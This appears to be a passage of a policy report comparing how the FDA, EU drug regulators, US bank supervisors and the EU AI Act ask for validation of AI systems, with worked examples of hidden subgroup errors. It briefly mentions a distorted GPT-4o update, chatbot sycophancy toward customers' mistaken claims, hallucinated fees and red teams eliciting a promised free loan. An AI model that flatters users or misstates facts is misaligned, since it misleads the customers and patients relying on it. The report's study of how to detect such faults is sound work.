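The guidance was still a draft in early October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a second-tier priority for the next 12 months, so the FDA will publish it only if resources permit. Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* notes that the draft excludes wellness and sports products, even if they show an oxygen reading. Since January 2026, more wearables that estimate oxygen may count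 as wellness products, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*.

Some manufacturers already publish results by skin tone. Philips (2026) announced that a newly cleared sensor had an Arms of 1.6 points and that its accuracy varied by less than 0.5 points between light and dark skin. The 0.5-point figure covers only saturations between 85% and 100%. The FDA says the differences found in earlier studies were greatest at lower saturations, so a buyer should ask for the results below 85% as well.

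### What the FDA asks of AI devices

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that this route doesn't require a prospective study of clinical effectiveness, and that the earlier product may itself have had little validation.

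The FDA's main document on the subject is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), another draft from January 2025. Like all FDA guidance, it consists mostly of recommendations rather than requirements. It defines AI bias as a tendency to produce "incorrect results in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable, way", which is close to this report's definition of a systematic distortion.

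In one of its examples, a ruler appears only in photographs of melanomas, so a model can use the ruler as a shortcut. Test data with the same flaw won't reveal that the model relies on the ruler. The FDA therefore recommends that test cases generally come from different hospitals than the training cases, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Developers can clean up their training data, but they should process test data only as the device would in real use.

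Results should include confidence intervals and be broken down by site, equipment and patient characteristics such as sex, age, race and severity of disease. If users can change the alert threshold, the breakdown should cover each setting. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, manufacturers should also plan the subgroup analysis in advance, which makes it harder to report only the groups with good results. But a breakdown that follows the recommendation can still fail to reveal a serious performance gap if the groups are too small.

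The FDA calls the source of the correct labels a reference standard, and asks how the manufacturer established it, how uncertain it is, and what happened to cases with an unclear or missing answer. If clinicians supplied the labels, the manufacturer should report their number and qualifications, what information they saw, whether they worked independently, and how much they disagreed. These details would help a reviewer judge how noisy the labels are, but wouldn't expose an error that all the clinicians share.

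According to the summary on Mondaq, a manufacturer validating a device should show that it meets its specifications and that users can interact with it and understand it. But understanding an output does not ensure a better decision. A doctor may know exactly what a risk score of 80% means and still accept it when it is wrong, so a study would also need to measure how much users rely on the output.

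AI developers often update their models, but a manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan allows some changes without a new clearance. In the plan, the manufacturer describes in advance what it will modify and how it will assess the result, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. If the plan checked only overall accuracy, a distorted version could pass, as with the GPT-4o update. A safer plan would set limits for each important subgroup and for errors in each direction.

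The FDA recommends that a device's instructions describe any tools for monitoring its performance after release, if users need to monitor it to keep the device safe and effective. This leaves part of the monitoring to hospitals, which may lack the staff or outcome data to do it.

By early October 2026, the FDA had finished only some of the relevant guidance:

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Planned changes to AI devices | Final, August 2025 |
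| Software that supports clinical decisions | Final, updated January 2026 |
| Evidence and monitoring for AI devices | Draft, January 2025; top priority to finish |
| Pulse oximeters | Draft, January 2025; second-tier priority |
| Generative AI devices | Discussion paper, August 2026; draft guidance planned |

The FDA's final guidance on planned changes is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency's guidance on clinical decisions explains which software the law doesn't treat as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images can't be exempt, but some programs that give doctors recommendations based on written medical information can. A distorted summary or recommendation could therefore reach doctors without FDA review.

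Generative AI, including language models, is hard to fit into the existing process because nobody can test every possible question. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a two-stage approach that the FDA is considering, modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A device would first go through benchmark tests covering knowledge, safety, communication and how well its performance carries over to new situations. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance in realistic conditions, for example by running it in a hospital without letting its output affect care, or by having it talk to actors who play patients. The second stage could reveal distortions that a benchmark misses. For example, it could show that a device agrees with a patient's mistaken theory, but only if the actors are told to propose one. The paper doesn't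 commit the FDA to this approach.

### What cleared devices disclose, and which ones manufacturers recall

Researchers have used the FDA's public records to check how much evidence manufacturers disclose. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* states its count in the title. Testing on patient outcomes is a demanding standard that many diagnostic tools, AI or not, would fail. But the records also have gaps in more basic information. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 903 AI devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported clinical performance study. One of those studies gave results by sex and two gave results by age.

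*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examines whether missing validation predicts recalls. The researchers matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and classified each device's validation as absent, based on existing data, or based on a prospective trial. Manufacturers had recalled 60 devices (6.3%), many of them more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of the 182 recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

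Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. If manufacturers recalled 3% of devices with reported validation, they would recall about 8% of the others. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also found that missing information on clinical studies was among the strongest predictors of a recall. The two studies probably cover many of the same devices, so their findings are only partly independent.

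The link doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public reports, so some devices in the "no validation" group may have had unpublished studies. They also left out software fixes that the manufacturer didn't label as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. Other differences between the groups may matter. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead to hasty launches. But these companies may also sell more units, which would give users more chances to notice a fault, and the analysis didn't adjust for sales.

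A recall, like a complaint, depends on someone noticing the fault. An oximeter that reads 2 percentage points too high for some patients gives plausible numbers every time, so a low recall rate is weak evidence that a device is equally accurate for all patients.

Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require prospective studies, or grant temporary clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Either would provide evidence that is often missing today. To detect a distortion like the oximeter's, the studies would also have to report the direction of the errors and enough results from each group of patients. The same devices would have passed a larger trial that reported only Arms.

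## Validation practice in medicines manufacturing, banking and general AI law

A device manufacturer has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell a product. Drug manufacturers and banks mostly validate AI systems they will use themselves, and inspectors or examiners review the validation later. The rules for both industries focus on how to validate a system and who should do it, and rarely set a score the system must reach.

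### What the draft Annex 22 asks of drug factories

Companies that make medicines for the European Union must follow its good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules, wherever their factories are. In July 2025, European regulators published Annex 22, a draft annex to those rules that covers AI. As Drapeau (2026) explains in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the six-page draft with an international body of drug inspectorates.

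The draft covers models used in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static (their parameters don't change in use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output).

Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera system to reject filled vials that have floating particles or cracked glass. The manufacturer would have to describe the images the model will receive, including rare kinds, and divide them into relevant subgroups, such as types of defect. The test data would need enough cases from every subgroup to give reliable results. As with the pneumothorax classifier, a weakness will still stay hidden if nobody thinks of the subgroup it affects.

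The model also has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Suppose the manufacturer tests human inspectors and the model on the same 1,000 defective vials:

| Defect | Caught by inspectors | Caught by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Particles (900 vials) | 810 (90%) | 873 (97%) |
| Cracks (100 vials) | 70 (70%) | 40 (40%) |
| All | 880 (88%) | 913 (91.3%) |

The model does better overall but misses twice as many cracks. The draft allows different acceptance criteria for different subgroups, but its rule against a fall in performance doesn't explicitly apply to each subgroup. A manufacturer that compared only the totals could approve this model.

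Drapeau adds that most companies have never measured the error rate of the human process. They could do so by mixing vials with known defects into the inspectors' normal work. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025), an industry association, pointed out in its comments on the draft that AI may change a process so much that nobody can compare the old and new versions directly.

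The draft's suggested measures include sensitivity and specificity. For models that predict a number, ISPE proposed mean absolute error, mean squared error and root mean squared error. All three ignore the sign of each error, so, like the pulse-oximeter limit, they would not show whether a model tends to predict too high or too low unless the manufacturer also reported the average signed error.

### Labels, independence and the review of features

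Annex 22 is unusually strict about reference labels. Manufacturers would have to verify them by a process that makes them very likely to be correct, such as independent checks by several experts or a laboratory test. The laboratory test guards better against errors that the experts share.

The test data must also play no part in building the model. According to Drapeau, the draft calls for a controlled store with logged access and no copies elsewhere, and would bar staff who have handled the test data from training the same model. A developer who has seen the test vials might otherwise adjust the model to suit them, even unintentionally. ISPE accepts that test data should be independent but asked the regulators to remove much of the detail, which it considers very difficult to apply.

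Independent data can still share a flaw with the training data. If every cracked vial in both sets came from one production line, the model could learn to recognise that line's lighting instead of the cracks and still score well on the test. To catch such shortcuts, the draft has manufacturers record which features contributed to each decision, using methods such as SHAP or LIME, and review those features before they approve the results. This will work best when the reviewer already suspects a particular shortcut, because attribution methods are poor at revealing unknown ones.

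A paired-input test would provide stronger evidence, but the draft doesn't require one. A factory could run one cheaply by photographing the same vial under two kinds of lighting. If the system's answer changes, the lighting must be affecting it.

### Confidence scores without calibration

The draft would have manufacturers log the model's confidence in each prediction, where applicable, and set a threshold below which the model flags a case as undecided. This is a form of abstention, which few other rules mention. But the draft doesn't require the confidence to be calibrated.

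Suppose the model's confidence averages 98% over 10,000 vials and never falls below a threshold of 90%. A calibrated model would make about 200 errors, while one that was right only 95% of the time would make 500. The second model's log could still look the same as the first's, and it would not flag any vials as undecided.

A manufacturer can partly avoid this problem by counting the test errors above each possible cut-off and choosing the threshold from those counts, instead of taking the scores at face value. This works if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong. It may still fail for cracks if the model is as confident about cracked vials as about sound ones, so the manufacturer should repeat the count for each type of defect. The manufacturer would also already have the data to check calibration, since the draft calls for both logged scores and verified labels.

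ISPE mentioned calibration, naming the Brier score among measures it considers more suitable for generative AI than the usual classification scores. It was arguing that generative AI should be allowed, and did not ask for a calibration requirement for the classifiers that the draft covers.

### Monitoring and human review in the draft

Once the model is in use, the manufacturer has to control changes to it, check its performance and monitor whether its inputs still resemble the test data. For example, glass from a new supplier might reflect light differently, and input monitoring could reveal this before anyone has counted the missed defects.

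The draft allows less testing of the model if a person makes the final decision, but the manufacturer must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual task. Staff may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the model was tested. Drapeau describes this as an inverse relationship, in which weaker evidence about the model calls for stronger evidence about the people.

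ISPE objected that reviewing every output could discourage companies from using machine learning. It suggested software that flags anomalies and deviations in performance to an expert. That would save time and might catch a sudden failure, but if a model has always accepted cracked vials, the software would see nothing unusual to flag. Regular checks on a random sample of accepted vials would address this problem.

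### Should language models be allowed in critical work?

The draft would exclude generative AI, including large language models, from critical manufacturing applications. It would allow its use for other work if qualified staff confirm that the output is suitable.

ISPE wants regulators to allow these models when a manufacturer can justify the risk. It also considers the split between "critical" and "non-critical" uses too crude, and says the draft does not properly define "direct impact". A scale with several levels would let the required evidence increase with the risk.

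Drapeau gives four reasons why the draft's controls don't transfer easily to language models:

- The manufacturer can't inspect the training data, so it can't prove that the test cases were absent from it.
- When a model explains its reasoning, the explanation is more generated text and may not describe how it reached the answer.
- The probability a model assigns to its next word is not the probability that its statement is true.
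- A supplier may change the model without the manufacturer noticing.

A company can partly address some of these problems. It can test a model on confidential records written after the model's release, which makes a leak unlikely, though similar documents may exist elsewhere. It can also use its own material to measure how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Unannounced changes are harder to deal with and probably require a contract that guarantees notice.

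Determinism wouldn't solve the problem of distortion either, because a deterministic model can be wrong in the same direction every time.

Drapeau proposes qualifying the person and the system together, as drug manufacturers do with sterile filling. Their staff carry out the whole filling process with a growth medium in place of the drug, and the result depends on the room, the equipment and the workers' technique. The equivalent for AI would test whether a particular reviewer, using a particular version of a system for a particular task, can spot an invented reference, an unsupported causal claim or an altered fact under realistic time pressure.

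This test uses planted errors, so it would produce a detection rate, which a general course on AI cannot. It could also take a lot of work, because Drapeau would reassess the qualification whenever the person's role, the system, the version or the task changes. A site with 50 reviewers, three tasks each and four model updates a year might need 600 assessments annually. Testing only a sample of reviewers after minor updates would reduce the work, but could miss someone who has started to trust the system too much.

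According to Drapeau, the FDA sent a manufacturer a warning letter in April 2026 for using AI-generated specifications and production records without a proper check by its quality unit.

EMA is reconsidering the exclusion. Its *Good manufacturing practice*, the notice for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, says the 2025 consultation suggested support for enabling generative AI. The agency asked experts how reliably guardrails can prevent or contain invented data, what evidence would prove this, and how they could stay effective when the model changes. It also asked whether some critical decisions should remain off limits to generative AI whatever the safeguards. Guardrails that block obvious fabrications might do little about a summary that is accurate but omits the one failed test, so the evidence would need to cover distortions of that kind.

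The exclusion is the regulators' draft position until they adopt a final text. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027.

### The FDA's credibility framework for drug decisions

In January 2025, the FDA published separate draft guidance on AI that helps show whether a drug is safe, effective or of good quality. Its test is whether the evidence makes a model's output credible for one defined purpose, called the context of use. In August 2026, Drapeau still described it as a draft.

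The framework has seven steps. The company defines the question it wants to answer, describes the model's role in answering it, and assesses the risk. It then plans the tests, carries them out, documents the results, and decides whether the evidence is adequate.

Risk depends on how much influence the model has compared with other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be. Suppose a model identifies which trial participants are at low enough risk of a life-threatening reaction to go home instead of staying under observation. The risk is high if the model alone decides, because an error could kill someone. It is lower if a laboratory test must confirm each decision.

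In this example the direction of error matters more than accuracy, because a high-risk participant who is sent home could die, while keeping a low-risk one in hospital costs money. The framework leaves the company to decide how to test for this, for example by limiting the share of high-risk participants whom the model classifies as low-risk. This flexibility suits a wide range of uses, but two companies could test the same model with very different rigour.

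The vocabulary also differs between fields. Data scientists use a "validation" set to tune a model, while drug manufacturers use "validation" to mean the evidence that a system is fit for use. ISPE warned that Annex 22 risks confusing the two. EMA and the FDA are working on a shared AI glossary of about 50 terms, which they expected to publish in the last quarter of 2026.

### Conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis in banks

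Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, estimate losses and look for money laundering. US supervisors set out how to manage such models in a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

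The guidance divides validation into three parts. One is a review of conceptual soundness, which examines whether the model's design makes sense, including its assumptions, data and the judgements behind it. If the theory is hard to assess, the bank can use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. Such a comparison is weak evidence if the other models use the same credit records. The guidance also advises banks to consider the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods.

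Another part is outcomes analysis. The guidance singles out "persistent deviations" beyond the bank's own thresholds as a possible reason to adjust or rebuild a model. A persistent deviation in one direction is a systematic distortion, but a bank may not see it in the totals. Suppose a model predicts that 4% of borrowers in each of two groups will default:

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
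|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 7,500 | 300 | 225 |
| Self-employed | 2,500 | 100 | 175 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 400 |

The overall forecast is perfect, but the model overstates the risk for employees by a third and badly understates it for the self-employed. The guidance describes outcomes analysis in general terms and doesn't call for results by subgroup.

A bank also sees outcomes only for the loans it makes, much as a hospital sees biopsy results only for the patients it refers. It could collect some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of applicants just below the cut-off, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

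Ongoing monitoring, the remaining part of validation, checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. All this also applies to purchased models, even if the seller keeps the code secret. Outcomes analysis is especially useful when the code is secret, because the bank needs only the model's predictions and its own loan records.

### Effective challenge and the limits of the bank guidance

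The Federal Reserve guidance is the clearest about who should check a model. It defines "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts who can also get the model changed. They need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation for others to act on their findings.

The expert testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update lacked that standing. But a reviewer can have both independence and standing and still not know where to look. An independent team that checks only overall default rates would approve the model in the example above.

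The guidance doesn't require a separate validation department, and it puts more weight on the rigour of a review than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. Validation should generally come before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model sooner if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely.

The guidance is not binding. Failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC bulletin that announced the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew several older documents, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

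The guidance leaves out generative AI and agentic AI, which can take a series of actions with little supervision, because both are new and changing quickly. The agencies said they would ask for public comments on how banks use such systems. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that other parts of a bank, such as legal, procurement and internal audit, will have to fill the gap. It also asks whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes.

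### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic AI

On 4 November 2026, the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that covers these systems. The OCC calls them "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The framework has sixteen components, and its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

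Validating such systems once may not be enough, because the same input can produce different outputs and a new prompt or a supplier's update can change the system's behaviour. The OCC's framework recognises both reasons, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) by the law firm Steptoe. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) states that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks to these conditions and to the possible harm.

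Morrison Foerster also reports that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. High accuracy scores can hide such events. Suppose a bank's chatbot states the wrong fee in one of every 2,000 conversations. It is 99.95% accurate, but at 100,000 conversations a month it misleads 50 customers. A random sample of 500 conversations has a 78% chance of containing no errors. A program that compares every quoted fee with the bank's price list could find nearly all of them, and would also show whether the wrong fees are usually too low.

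The framework itself addresses wrong fees. *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), on the website Legal 500, explains that the OCC suggests limiting what a system may tell customers automatically and verifying higher-stakes statements. After a failure, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independently verify the remedy. A systematic distortion can make affected customers easier to find because they met the same conditions, but only if the bank has kept the conversations.

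*OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, in the National Law Review, lists kinds of testing that the framework mentions. These include adversarial tests, which use inputs designed to cause failures, red teams, who act as attackers, subjective testing, and language models that grade the output. A red team might get a chatbot to promise a free loan. That would prove that the fault exists, but it wouldn't show how often ordinary customers are quoted an interest rate that is too low. A grading model could estimate this from stored conversations, if the bank checks the model's grades against its own experts' grades.

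A bank could easily add a paired-input test for sycophancy, asking the chatbot about a fee once neutrally and once on behalf of a customer who insists the fee doesn't apply.

Mayer Brown (2026), in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"*, reports that under the framework a bank may describe a system's purpose in testable terms and specify which actions require approval, abstention or escalation to a person. Activity outside that purpose may count as a failure of control even if the result looks reasonable. For example, a chatbot meant to refer tax questions to an adviser could fail by answering one correctly, and an accuracy test would not detect that failure.

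The most consequential, autonomous or rapidly changing systems may warrant more frequent independent challenge or auditing. Human reviewers may also need expertise, information, time and authority, and according to the framework, a large volume of approvals can make oversight ineffective. Kasneci and Kasneci set nearly the same conditions for meaningful review.

All of these are suggestions. As Mayer Brown observes, the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The National Law Review article adds that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. Examiners may still ask about the points in it, so banks have some reason to prepare answers. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued state regulators' own version in September 2026.

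### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding and covers many sectors. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, help to select job applicants or form part of certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. Three of its articles address distortion most directly.

Article 10 of the Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may also process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias.

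Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee, override and stop the system. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the trial with AI-trained doctors suggests that awareness may not protect them from it. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs become part of its future inputs. For example, a hiring system could learn from its own past rejections and reject applicants from the same group more and more often. The article sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require calibration.

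An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Medicines regulators are still working out what the changes mean for their field. At the June 2026 meeting, EMA and national regulators asked the European Commission's staff for an analysis.

### Testing standards and third-party assurance

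Technical standards can supply some of the detail that laws leave out. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI systems. That series covers metamorphic testing, which includes paired-input tests. A company that follows the specification has a recognised basis for running such tests, but doing so is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

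A company can also follow every rule and still judge its own product poorly. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reports an early trial of a process in which outside assessors interview the people who build, run and use a system, rate its development against good practice, and write a report modelled on accountants' reports. The trial covered a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing support. Experts who reviewed the process thought it sound and usable.

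Two systems are too few to show how many faults such assessments miss. Interviews also depend on what people inside the organisation know, and probably nobody at the hospital using the health-cost algorithm could have told an assessor that it understated Black patients' illness. Assessors would also need access to the records. A trial on systems with planted distortions would show how many the process finds.

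### What each set of rules asks for

The table compares four sets of rules. "Required" means the text sets a clear expectation, though Annex 22 is still a draft. "Suggested" means a bank may choose another approach. The OCC column relies on the law firms' summaries, and a dash means those summaries don't mention the measurement.

| Measurement | Draft Annex 22 | SR 26-2 | OCC framework | EU AI Act (high-risk) |
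|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results by subgroup | Required | Absent | – | Required where appropriate |
| Verified reference labels | Required | Absent | – | Required only as far as possible |
| Test on separate data | Required | Suggested | – | Required |
| Review of the features a model uses | Required | Suggested | – | Absent |
| Calibration | Absent | Absent | – | Absent |
| Abstention when unsure | Required where applicable | Absent | Suggested | Absent |
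| Paired-input tests | Absent | Absent | – | Absent |
| Grading of generated text | Absent | Absent | Suggested | Absent |
| Measured performance of human reviewers | Required if the model gets less testing | Absent | – | Absent |
| Monitoring after release | Required | Suggested | Suggested | Required |
| Planted distortions to test the validation itself | Absent | Absent | – | Absent |
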